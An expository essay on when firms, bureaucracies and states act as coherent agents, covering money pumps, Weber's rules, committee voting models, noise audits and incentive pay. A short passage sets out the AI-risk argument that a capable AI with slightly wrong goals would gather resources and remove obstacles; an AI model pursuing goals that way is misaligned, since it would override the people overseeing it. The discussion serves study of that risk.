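# Firms, states and bureaucracies as agents more coherent than their members

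## What it means for an organization to act as one agent

People talk about firms and states as single actors, both in everyday speech and in much of economics and political science. They say that a company wants a larger share of the market, or that a government has decided to build a dam. Taken literally, this is odd, because a company consists of many people with different jobs, interests and opinions, and none of them has to want what the company wants. Philosophers, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked when a group of people really behaves like one agent with goals, and how well it keeps to them.

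Individuals are not very good at keeping to their choices. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-way question twice within one survey, a few other questions apart. Over 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent changed their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if people flipped coins. For a 1948 study that asked voters about their choice twice, a month apart, Jenke and King calculate a rate between 11 and 33 percent. People are also inconsistent when money is at stake. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed people each of 47 pairs of gambles four times, and at the end played out one of the chosen gambles for real. Any two choices from the same pair differed about 19 percent of the time.

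People also make plans and drop them. Someone who means to save for retirement can put it off every month for thirty years. Yet organizations staffed by such people spend years designing airliners, whose thousands of parts have to fit together, and run pension systems that pay out decades after the first contribution.

### Agents and coherence

An agent is a system whose behaviour one can explain and predict well by giving it goals and beliefs. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, sets it out with one of Dennett's favourite examples, a chess computer. One could try to work out its next move from the state of its circuits, but that would be a hopeless labour. It is far easier to suppose that the machine wants to win and knows the rules, and to ask what a good player would do. Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance". (If someone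 spills water on the keyboard, the circuits become the better guide again.)

This definition doesn't require a brain or consciousness, so philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit can apply it to groups. But treating a committee as an agent gains nothing if an observer can better predict its decisions from who sits on it and what each member wants. Moen thinks this happens more often than defenders of group agency allow.

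Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of goals, across options, over time and between its parts. An organization is coherent to the extent that it doesn't choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A, it keeps its plans, and its departments don't undo one another's work.

### Choices that run in a circle

Suppose a firm leases warehouse A, and a broker will switch the lease to another building for a fee of $10,000. The operations department approves a move from A to B, because B is closer to the customers. Finance then approves a move from B to C, because the rent is lower. The safety office inspects C, dislikes the fire exits and approves a move from C to A. Each department thought the improvement was worth the fee, but the firm is back in warehouse A with $30,000 less. Since no department has changed its mind, they could approve the same three moves again.

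This is a money pump, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) traces to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955. In its example, a person who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A pays a dollar for each swap and ends up with the original computer and $97 out of $100. Preferences that loop like this are called intransitive. One person can form them innocently. Someone choosing among jobs, for example, may ignore a small difference in pay at each step in favour of more interesting work, and then find that the differences have added up to one too large to ignore. The firm's case is stranger because each department may rank all three buildings consistently, and the loop arises only from the way the firm combines their decisions.

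Returning to the starting point is not enough to show that an agent is incoherent, though. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), an essay on whether advanced AI will pursue goals, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not pumped any money out of this traveller, who wanted to see Paris. Likewise, a firm might try three warehouses to learn which is best. We can't call its moves a failure without knowing what the firm was trying to achieve.

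A loop in preferences can also cost little. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, used the money pump argument to measure inconsistency as the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting it. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives a small example. A shopper pays $11 for one basket on a day when a second basket costs $8. Later, the shopper pays $9 for the second basket when the first costs $7. Each time the shopper passed up the cheaper basket, so each choice implies a preference that the other contradicts. A trader who had bought each basket on the day it was cheaper, for $15 in all, could have sold both to the shopper for the $20 the shopper spent. The trader's profit would be $5, or 25 percent of the shopper's spending.

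Real shoppers lose much less. In two years of supermarket records from 494 households, Echenique and colleagues found inconsistent choices in 396, but hardly any of these households stood to lose much. The extractable sum was about 6 percent of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. They could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained even that, though their test tends to miss real inconsistency. With 26 shopping periods there are some 4 × 10²⁵ possible loops, far too many to check, so they based the estimate on short ones. Kader has since sampled loops of every length in the same data and got nearly the same result.

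### Plans and departments

Time consistency means carrying out a plan when the time comes, if nothing relevant has changed. An airline that cancels an aircraft order because the price of fuel has doubled is therefore not being time-inconsistent.

The usual way to fail is to give too much weight to whatever is close at hand. Suppose, for illustration, that a person values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A reward of 60 that is ten days away is worth 60/11, or about 5.5. A reward of 100 that comes two days later is worth 100/13, or about 7.7, so the person plans to wait for it. On the tenth day, the smaller reward is worth its full 60 and the larger one only 100/3, or about 33, so the person takes the 60. Only the time left until each reward has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the failed retirement saver in the same way.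 A firm does the same when it schedules an overhaul of its machines for December, then skips it because the quarter's results would look better without one.

An agent can also abandon a plan midway and end up worse off without any such bias. The philosopher John Broome discusses Abraham, who must either obey God and sacrifice his son Isaac or save him. Abraham may find that neither option is better and that they are not equal either. It is then defensible to set out for the mountain and also to turn back at the foot of it, although turning back is plainly worse than never having left, because by then the trust between father and son has gone. Similarly, an organization that cannot weigh two aims against each other, such as loyalty to its home town and survival, could start closing a factory and stop halfway.

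Grace describes a company that runs through three chief executives with different views of everything, so it expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its core business the next. Their efforts cancel out without any sabotage, as when two people who want to go to different places keep taking turns driving. But opposition inside a firm is not always a failure of this kind. An auditor who stops a fraudulent sale blocks the sales department, yet both serve a firm that wants revenue and also wants to stay out of court.

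It can be hard to tell from outside whether a group is inactive because it is content or because its members are deadlocked. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way, so that car doesn't move either. If a ministry does nothing for a year, an observer would likewise have to look inside, or wait, to find out why.

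### What expected utility adds

A ranking of the options is enough to avoid circular preferences, but most real decisions also involve risk, and a ranking often can't settle those. In expected utility theory, an agent gives every possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. A drug company might have to choose between launching a product itself, with a 30 percent chance of a result worth 100 and otherwise nothing, and selling the licence for a certain 40. Knowing only that 100 is better than 40 and 40 is better than nothing, it couldn't decide. Launching has an expected value of 30, so it should sell.

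An organization that ranked its options by one set of numbers could not be led through a cycle of trades that loses it money, because A cannot have a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. It would drop a plan only if it learned something or its numbers changed. If one division put the chance of success at 30 percent and another at 60, they would be working from different beliefs, even if they agreed completely about the goal.

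The theory doesn't specify what an agent should want, and this has caused a long argument. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, whose case Grace reconstructs, observes that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature twitching on the floor, for example, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. By that standard, the firm with the three warehouses might simply value moving between them. Grace answers that coherence depends on the preferences a system actually has inside it, and not only on those an observer could infer from its behaviour. This answer works rather well for organizations, because their memos record preferences. If the firm's memos show that it wanted short routes, low rent and safe exits, but not the moves themselves, then the $30,000 was wasted and somebody in the firm has a reason to stop the waste.

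No physical system can do enough computation to work out the best action in every situation, so everything that pursues goals is at best what Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls a "pseudo-agent", somewhere on a spectrum that runs from the thermostat towards the perfect maximizer. Grace suspects that humans may not be very far along it.

### Rocks, thermostats and levels

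Consistency is not enough to make something an agent. Its goals must also help explain what happens. A rock passes all three tests, because it never pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, never abandons a plan, and has no parts in conflict. But it pursues no goals. Much the same is true of a shell company with no staff and no business.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much assuming a goal improves predictions of a system's behaviour. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. One forecast treats the mouse's movements as random, and the other assumes that it is after the cheese, with whatever level of skill fits best. The score is how much better the second forecast does. On the paper's logarithmic scale, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that goes there 80 percent of the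 time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The paper also proves that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, so the rock scores 0.

Some researchers doubt that such a score measures anything in the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and argue that a measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, treats the exact definition of goals and beliefs as an open problem. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, find that each condition for agency depends on a choice by the observer, such as where to draw the system's boundary. An observer could even attribute a goal of 20 degrees to a broken thermostat stuck at that temperature.

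This doesn't refute claims that organizations are coherent, but it does require them to be specific. They have to say, for example, whether a firm includes its contractors or its subsidiaries. They also have to name the level at which the coherence holds. A retail chain may look single-minded in its yearly accounts, where every decision seems to serve profit, and deeply divided in its weekly meetings, and both descriptions can be accurate. A claim that the chain is coherent at one of these levels has to predict something there that couldn't be predicted from a list of the people and their quarrels.

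### Coherence, capability and alignment

An organization's consistency is separate from how much it can do and from whether its goals are good, though people often confuse the three. Capability is the power to bring about results. Alignment is how closely the goals a system pursues match what its designers, or the people it affects, want.

An organization can be coherent, capable, or aligned with people's interests without being either of the other two. A tiny pressure group is coherent if it has campaigned for forty years, with the same leaflet, for one law, even if that law would harm nearly everyone and no legislator has ever read it. A conglomerate with superb engineers is capable even if its divisions wreck one another's products and poison the same river. A village relief committee may want exactly what the villagers want, but forget at each meeting what it decided at the last and never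 deliver any blankets.

The experiment with repeated gambles shows that individuals can gain one of the three without another. Spicer and colleagues found that as people repeated the choices, they became more consistent and relied more on simple rules of thumb, but did not get better at picking the gamble with the higher expected value. A procedure that makes an organization decide the same way every time could easily have the same effect, making the organization more coherent without improving its decisions, or locking in a bad one.

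The question of coherence entered the debate on AI because a well-known argument for danger seems to depend on capable systems being coherent. The argument is that a very capable AI with slightly wrong goals would be a catastrophe, since nearly any goal gives a reason to gather resources and remove obstacles. But that follows only if the system pursues its goal consistently. Grace points out that a system can push towards an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Humans don't clearly support either side, because they are both incoherent and extremely powerful, and Grace thinks they are close enough to maximizers "already to be alarming". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the errors of several 2025 models became less consistent the longer the models reasoned. It also includes a survey ranking animals, people, organizations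 and AI models by coherence. Organizations are relevant to the dispute because they have long been more powerful than any one person, and because somebody had to build whatever coherence they have out of people who lack it.

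## How hierarchy and rules make decisions more consistent than the people who take them

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of how organizations achieve coherence. His model of bureaucracy appeared in *Economy and Society* soon after his death in 1920. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes its core as a hierarchical, disciplined body of professional officials who follow impersonal rules and are appointed on merit. Weber called this model an "ideal type", meaning it is deliberately pure and no real ministry fits it completely.

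### Offices, rules and files

The model centers on the office rather than the person who holds it. In Weber's *Bureaucracy*, an office has fixed duties and a fixed share of authority, and rules limit the means of coercion its holder may use. The organization makes sure somebody carries out the duties continuously, and it employs only qualified people.

Suppose a tax inspector retires. The successor gets the same powers, rules and files, and the files show what the old inspector decided about each taxpayer and why. A baker with the same income as last year should therefore get the same bill, even if the new inspector doesn't know the baker or share the old inspector's opinion of bakers.

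Weber wanted to avoid the corruption, unfairness and nepotism that, according to HRM Guide's *Classical organization theory*, were common in nineteenth-century organizations. Avoiding them means restraining superiors as well as subordinates. In the Weber extracts in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, regular disciplinary procedures replace a superior's arbitrary power over subordinates, and officials can count on orderly promotion and provision for old age. An inspector whom the minister could dismiss on a whim would have a reason to go easy on the minister's friends.

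On this view, an organization is more consistent than its members because its decisions depend mostly on written rules and case files rather than on individual judgment. The same arrangement would have stopped the firm that paid to move from warehouse A to B to C and back to A. If its three departments had reported rent, distance and fire safety to one manager, who rated all three buildings on the same sheet, one building would have scored highest and the firm would have stayed there.

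### Small problems for limited minds

Weber explained why officials would treat similar cases alike, and the American social scientist Herbert Simon explained how people who can't think of everything could still decide sensibly. Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) grew out of his doctoral dissertation and, as *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) recounts, went through four editions in fifty years. EBSCO's *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior* describes the book's contrast between "economic man", who finds the best option, and "administrative man", who has limited knowledge and often settles for an option that is good enough.

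Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises about facts and premises about what is worth having. An organization can supply most of both kinds.

A bank loan officer working alone would have to think about the state of the economy, the bank's reserves, banking law and the applicant's honesty. The bank settles nearly all of this in advance by deciding how much risk it will accept, which documents count as proof of income, and how large a loan each level of income can support. The officer only has to check that the payslips are genuine and add them up. An ordinary person can do that well even when bored, and five hundred officers will mostly do it the same way.

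Some of these premises come as orders. Others come through training, reports and loyalty to the bank, so the officer may hardly notice them. Nobody at the bank has to solve the whole lending problem at once, which is why an organization can handle problems that none of its members could solve alone.

The bank's managers, who choose the premises, have limited minds too. If their income table leaves out what self-employed people earn, all five hundred officers will turn down the same good borrowers. An officer working alone might have made that mistake on some days and not on others. Central premises make the mistake uniform, but the bank can also correct it everywhere by changing one table.

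### Two reviewers, or three

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) calculated how much an organization gains from its structure in the simple task of deciding which projects to accept. Neither Weber nor Simon calculated this gain. The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model all want good projects, but each sometimes misjudges one. If *n* reviewers judge independently and each accepts a project with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *j* accept it is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*, times *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ. Adding this up for every *j* from the required number of votes to *n* gives the chance that the organization accepts the project.

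Suppose a reviewer accepts a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If two reviewers must both agree, a good project gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy, because in a chain of command a proposal reaches the higher level only if the lower one approves it. In their polyarchy, one approval is enough. A project is then turned down only if both reviewers reject it, so a good one gets through with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and a bad one with 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

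The hierarchy stops more bad projects than a single reviewer but also rejects more good ones, and the polyarchy does the reverse. A committee of three that decides by majority does better than a single reviewer on both counts. All three members accept a good project with probability 0.512, and exactly two accept it with probability 0.384, so the committee accepts it with probability 0.896. The committee accepts a bad project with probability 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216.

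The table shows what this is worth to a firm that reviews 100 projects, if each good project earns $1 million and each bad one loses $1 million. It leaves out the cost of the reviews.

| Procedure | Accepts a good project | Accepts a bad project | Profit if 50 of 100 are good | Profit if 80 of 100 are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.8 | 0.3 | $25.0m | $58.0m |
| Two, both must agree | 0.64 | 0.09 | $27.5m | $49.4m |
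| Two, either suffices | 0.96 | 0.51 | $22.5m | $66.6m |
| Majority of three | 0.896 | 0.216 | $34.0m | $67.4m |

Requiring a second approval makes the firm money when half the projects are bad, but when 80 percent are good, it costs so much that the firm would do better to approve everything and earn $60 million. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require more votes when the projects are worse.

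The same numbers show how much the verdict depends on who reviews a project. Given the same good project, two separate reviewers would disagree 32 percent of the time, two committees of three 19 percent, and two hierarchies 46 percent. The hierarchies disagree most because each approves a good project with probability 0.64, which is closer to a coin flip than a single reviewer's 0.8. Adding levels of approval can therefore make an organization less consistent about good ideas, even as it becomes more consistent about rejecting bad ones.

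Reviews also cost money. The committee needs three for each project, while the hierarchy needs only 1.55 on average when half the projects are good, because many projects never reach the higher level. Per 100 projects, the committee earns $6.5 million more and does 145 more reviews, so it is the better choice only if a review costs less than about $45,000. With nine reviewers, a majority would accept 98 percent of good projects and 10 percent of bad ones. Errors would disappear only with infinitely many reviewers, so Sah and Stiglitz conclude that no organization should aim for perfection.

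They add that this may explain why even senior people in large organizations feel powerless. More important decisions need approval from more people, so each person has less influence over the outcome.

Requiring several approvals hurts unfamiliar ideas most. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, points out that nearly all the big office equipment companies saw no market for photocopying, and that Xerox was an exception. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on pricing financial options before one of them accepted it. If there had been only one office equipment company or one journal, a single wrong rejection could have stopped the idea for good.

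### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these gains require the reviewers' errors to be independent, as Sah states. If three reviewers had the same teacher and always made the same mistakes, their majority would accept good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3, the same as a single reviewer. Adding members does not cancel correlated errors, which are mistakes that members tend to make together.

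According to *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), *k* judges whose biases have a correlation of ρ remove bias as well as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges remove bias only as well as 12/10.9, or about 1.1, independent judges, but the random variation in their average falls to 29 percent of one judge's. Such a panel would give nearly the same answer every time and be almost as biased as any single member. The same worry applies to committees made of copies of one AI model.

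Meetings can stop people from judging independently, even when they think differently. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony, who studies decision-making, gives the example of three colleagues forecasting next year's inflation. If each writes down a forecast, the numbers will be very different. If their boss speaks first, the others drift towards the boss's number, so the group looks united but gains little from having three members.

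Independent panels can also reach different decisions. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, gave some submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021). Since each committee rejected most papers, random choices would have overlapped far less.

### What each handover loses

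In a hierarchy, orders also have to travel down and reports have to travel up, and their distortion on the way is called control loss. According to *Long Review*, the economist Gordon Tullock's *Economic Hierarchies* is about what determines the size, scope and structure of such organizations. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that control loss is why a firm cannot profitably grow forever.

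If 90 percent of an instruction's intent survives each handover, 81 percent survives two and 53 percent survives six. Canbäck noted in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002) that no American company had more than ten levels of hierarchy. Ten levels mean nine handovers, which would leave 39 percent. The 90 percent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that nobody along the way repairs the damage.

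Firms can reduce the number of handovers by giving each manager more subordinates, which is called widening the span of control. Reaching 4,096 workers takes six handovers with four subordinates per manager, but only four with eight. If 90 percent of the intent survives each handover, the share that reaches the workers rises from 53 to 66 percent. The firm also needs 585 managers instead of 1,365. But each manager has less time for each subordinate. If this lowers the share that survives each handover to below about 85 percent, less of the intent reaches the workers than it did with four subordinates per manager.

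Another remedy is to skip levels. If a safety inspector reports directly to the board, the report passes through one handover instead of six. Written rules skip levels on the way down, since the clerk at the bottom can read the same text that the director signed. This is a further argument for Weber's files, although the clerk may still misunderstand the text.

Audits can restore some of what is lost when an instruction passes from person to person. Suppose each of six handovers preserves 90 percent of the instruction, so that 53 percent survives to the end. If auditors compare the work with the original instruction after the third handover and restore half of what is missing, the final share rises to 63 percent. Economic models of supervision suggest that employees who can't tell when someone is checking have a reason to follow the instruction all the time.

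Sah thinks fallible communication is a more fundamental obstacle than the cost of staff. A firm that could hire unlimited staff for free would still lose facts and nuances as people talked to each other, and every attempt to coordinate would add delay.

Putting more decisions in fewer hands avoids some of this talk, but it makes the results depend heavily on a few people. Sah compares this to dividing a fortune among investment managers. With fewer managers, the average return can stay the same, but returns vary more. The choice of one person who appoints many successors can also help or harm the organization for years, even after that person leaves.

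### How far apart professionals are

A company with offices, files and several levels of approval can still give customers very different answers. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence of this. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same, as distinct from bias, which is error in a common direction.

A noise audit measures how much professionals' judgments vary by having many of them judge the same case separately. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* describes a 2015 audit at a large insurance company with 48 underwriters, who decide what premium a client should pay. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) gives Kahneman's measure, the difference between two underwriters' premiums divided by the average of the two. Premiums of $9,500 and $10,500, for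 example, differ by 10 percent.

*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median difference between underwriters at one insurance company was 55 percent. At that rate, one underwriter might quote a client $7,250 and another $12,750. The company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43 percent. The company's executives had expected much less variation, and so did the median respondent when three researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgements would vary. One executive put the yearly cost of the underwriters' inconsistency in the hundreds of millions of dollars, since high quotes drove clients away and low ones lost money.

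An investment firm found variation like the insurer's when it gave its analysts identical accounts of one company. Their valuations differed by 44 percent on average. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) finds that differences among the experts who rated published research mattered considerably more than the sources of bias it examined, such as gender and affiliation.

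The three researchers divide this variation into three kinds. Level noise comes from people who are stricter than their colleagues about everything, and pattern noise from people who react differently to particular cases. Occasion noise arises within one person, like the changed answers of people who face the same gamble twice. Reassigning the strictest underwriter would reduce level noise, but it wouldn't help with a radiologist who reads the same image differently on two days.

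People disagree least when a fact settles the matter. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compares the figures that professional analysts put into their financial models. Their figures for the risk-free interest rate, which is largely visible in the market, agreed within a set tolerance in 66 percent of pairs. Their figures for a company's overall cost of capital, which depends on several judgements, agreed in only 13 percent. This fits Simon's account rather well, since people agree when they start from the same premises and differ more when the organization leaves the premises to them.

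### What written rules changed

The insurance audit measured disagreement but did not test a way to reduce it. American courts provide better evidence of the effect of rules, because they introduced strict rules and later relaxed them.

In the 1970s, the federal judge Marvin Frankel campaigned against arbitrary sentences. Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds* describes two men who had each cashed counterfeit checks for less than $60. One got 30 days in prison and the other got 15 years. The men might have differed in ways that mattered, so researchers also gave 208 federal judges the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges' sentences for the same case typically differed by more than three years.

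Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which led to guidelines that set a range for each sentence. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared the average sentences of judges with similar caseloads. In 1986–87, before the guidelines, two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months, and the gap then narrowed. Even before the reform, the gap was much smaller than the three-year difference in the invented cases, partly because a judge who is harsh in one case and lenient in the next can have an ordinary average.

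In 2005, the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. Disparity between judges then doubled, strategy+business reports. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014) examined this change using records that linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges. The fall in disparity when the rules came in and the rise when they weakened are together stronger evidence that the rules mattered than the fall alone, which could have had many causes.

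Some legal scholars argued that the guidelines had failed to reduce disparity and probably increased it. They drew attention to prosecutors, police and probation officers, who remain free to decide what reaches the judge when a rule binds only the judge. Many judges also disliked the guidelines. José Cabranes complained in 1994 of "arcane and mechanistic computations" that undermined the legitimacy of sentences. Kahneman replied that each judge feels sure of having weighed all the details and finds it hard to believe that a respected colleague would weigh them differently. When judges regained discretion, Black defendants were among those hurt most, so the guidelines had apparently reduced some bias as well as noise.

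A procedure that structures people's judgements may do less for consistency than a rule that limits their answers. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* describes seven experts who estimated disease risks for the sihek, a rare kingfisher, before its release into the wild. They gave estimates in two rounds, under a protocol that includes discussion. Between the rounds, the differences among them grew for nine of the 20 quantities, shrank for seven and stayed the same for four. Averaging the estimates still gives the project a single number for each quantity, but the experts did not come much closer to agreeing.

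Sibony recommends collecting independent judgements before any discussion, and asking people to compare cases with each other instead of scoring each one on an absolute scale. An algorithm is the most consistent option, because it gives the same answer to the same case every time. Sibony acknowledges that it can also repeat the bias of the people whose judgements went into it.

### When the rule becomes the goal

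The sociologist Robert Merton accepted much of Weber's case. In the essay reproduced in *Sociological Theory*, he calls technical efficiency the chief merit of bureaucracy and praises its precision, speed and continuity. But he argues that the discipline behind these strengths also changes what officials want. An organization needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it trains and rewards them for doing so. In time, they come to value following the rules for its own sake, whether or not the rules still serve their purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

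One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that the voyage to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, even though he had gone with an American expedition on a ship that flew the American flag.

The ruling was consistent, and the officials might well have told any other applicant the same. But an observer could have predicted their next decision better by assuming that they were protecting the regulation than by assuming that they were choosing good citizens. When rules become ends in themselves, an organization can remain coherent while the goal that explains its behaviour changes.

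Defenders of rules can reply that an organization can let officials depart from a rule in cases its drafters did not foresee, or let people appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. Economists have studied such appeals in agencies that pay out benefits, and the project model can illustrate their effects. Suppose officials approve 80 percent of valid claims and 30 percent of invalid ones, and a second official with the same error rates decides each appeal independently. If all rejected claimants appeal, the agency approves 96 percent of valid claims but also 51 percent of invalid ones. If all rejected claimants with valid claims appeal but only a third of the others do, the agency still approves 96 percent of valid claims but only 37 percent of invalid ones. Appeals therefore help most when people with valid claims are more likely to use them, and much less if only people with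 lawyers do.

Discretion is riskier because it can bring back the differences that the rules removed, as it did in sentencing. An agency can limit this by requiring written reasons for every exception. If officials keep making the same exception, the agency can add it to the rule.

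## How pay and accounting give a firm a goal its employees need not share

A written rule can specify which rate a tax clerk should apply, but not which customer a travelling salesperson should visit again, and nobody at headquarters can see whether the visit took place. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where "agent" just means a person who works on behalf of someone else, the principal. The agent has different interests from the principal and knows more about the work.

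A salesperson may care only about getting home early. The firm doesn't have to change that, as long as it can reward the salesperson enough for work that benefits the firm.

### Paying for effort nobody can see

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) derives the standard model. Output is effort plus noise, or *x* = *e* + *ε*. The noise has variance *s* and covers everything the salesperson can't control, such as a customer's bankruptcy. Pay is a fixed sum plus a share *b* of output. Effort is as bad for the salesperson as losing ½*ce*² in pay, so each extra hour is more tiresome than the last. The salesperson also dislikes risk. A share of uncertain output makes pay uncertain, which in the model is as bad as losing ½*rb*²*s* for certain, where *r* measures risk aversion.

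The salesperson adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens when *ce* = *b*, so effort is *b*/*c*. The firm foresees this and picks the share *b* that maximizes the joint gain, which is output minus the costs of effort and risk, or *e* − ½*ce*² − ½*rb*²*s*. Substituting *b*/*c* for *e* and maximizing gives *b* = 1/(1 + *rcs*). The fixed sum doesn't affect effort and only determines how the two sides divide the gain.

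Suppose *r* = 2, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, with money in units of $100,000.

| Share of output *b* | Effort | Average output | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | $25,000 | $3,125 | $3,125 | $18,750 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | $75,000 | $28,125 | $28,125 | $18,750 |
| 1 | 1 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

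If the firm could see effort and pay for it directly, it would ask for an effort of 1, and the joint gain would be $50,000. A salesperson who keeps all the output works just as hard but bears so much risk that the gain disappears. The best share is one half, which leads the salesperson to make half the ideal effort. So a firm can get useful work out of someone who is indifferent to its success, but in this example it loses half the possible gain. It would lose nothing if the salesperson and the firm wanted the same thing, as some writers expect of firms staffed by copies of one AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) points out that the best share in that case is zero.

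Better measurement reduces the loss. If the variance of the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the best share rises to 0.83 and the joint gain to about $41,700. A firm can reduce the noise by comparing salespeople with each other, since a slump that hits all of them is little evidence of how hard any one of them worked. But people whose pay depends on outdoing their colleagues have less reason to help them.

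Keeping the share the same for every sale also matters. Many firms instead pay a lump sum for reaching a monthly target. Holmström describes how a salesperson who can't reach the target near the end of a month can hold back sales to get a head start on the next. Someone who has already reached the target can do the same. A constant share removes the reason to shift sales between months.

### Jobs with several tasks

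Most jobs involve more than one task, and a firm can usually measure some better than others. Holmström and Milgrom start from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and clear writing.

Suppose a teacher is content to work eight hours a day for a salary and doesn't mind how the hours are split between test practice and class discussion. The school asks for four hours of each and gets them. Then it adds a bonus for test scores. However small the bonus is, an hour of practice now earns more than an hour of discussion, so the teacher spends all eight hours on practice.

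Holmström and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a house. They prove that if care can't be measured, is essential to the job and competes with speed for the builder's time, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing early, even if the builder doesn't mind risk at all. Unlike the simpler model, the proof assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus. The result also weakens when progress on one task makes another easier. If pupils who can spell are easier to teach to write, a bonus for spelling also encourages the teaching of writing.

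The problem is worse when an employee can raise the measured result by doing something worthless to the firm. Suppose a salesperson can add a dollar to recorded sales with the same effort by really selling or by padding the figures. With a share *b* and the same cost of effort as before, the salesperson does *b* of each. The firm gains *b* from the real selling, and the two kinds of effort together cost *b*². The best share is again one half, even though there is no noise and nobody minds risk. Holmström's example of such padding is the Atlanta school system, where investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

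Firms can respond by splitting up the work, so that one employee does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary. They can also use rules in place of bonuses. A salaried employee who works at home may watch television instead of working, so the firm requires employees to come to the office. On this view, many of the rules that people complain about exist because the firm can't measure results well enough to pay for them.

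Firms therefore tend to combine fixed pay with tight rules, and commission with freedom. In the American electronics industry, independent sales agents earned only commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while employed salespeople earned fixed wages and could not. Firms used employees more often where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains show a similar contrast in pay for nearly the same job. Holmström and Milgrom report that a franchisee paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales, while the manager of a chain-owned restaurant typically got no explicit bonus. These comparisons fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations, because people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a salaried job.

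Holmström argues that when most employees have fixed pay, career concerns largely guide their work. People want to impress whoever decides on promotions, and they can see how from a published performance figure. Even a change in the accounting system can alter what they do, though little pay depends on it.

### Teams that share what they produce

The salesperson had a sales record. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) describes the harder case, in which team members can see only what they produce together.

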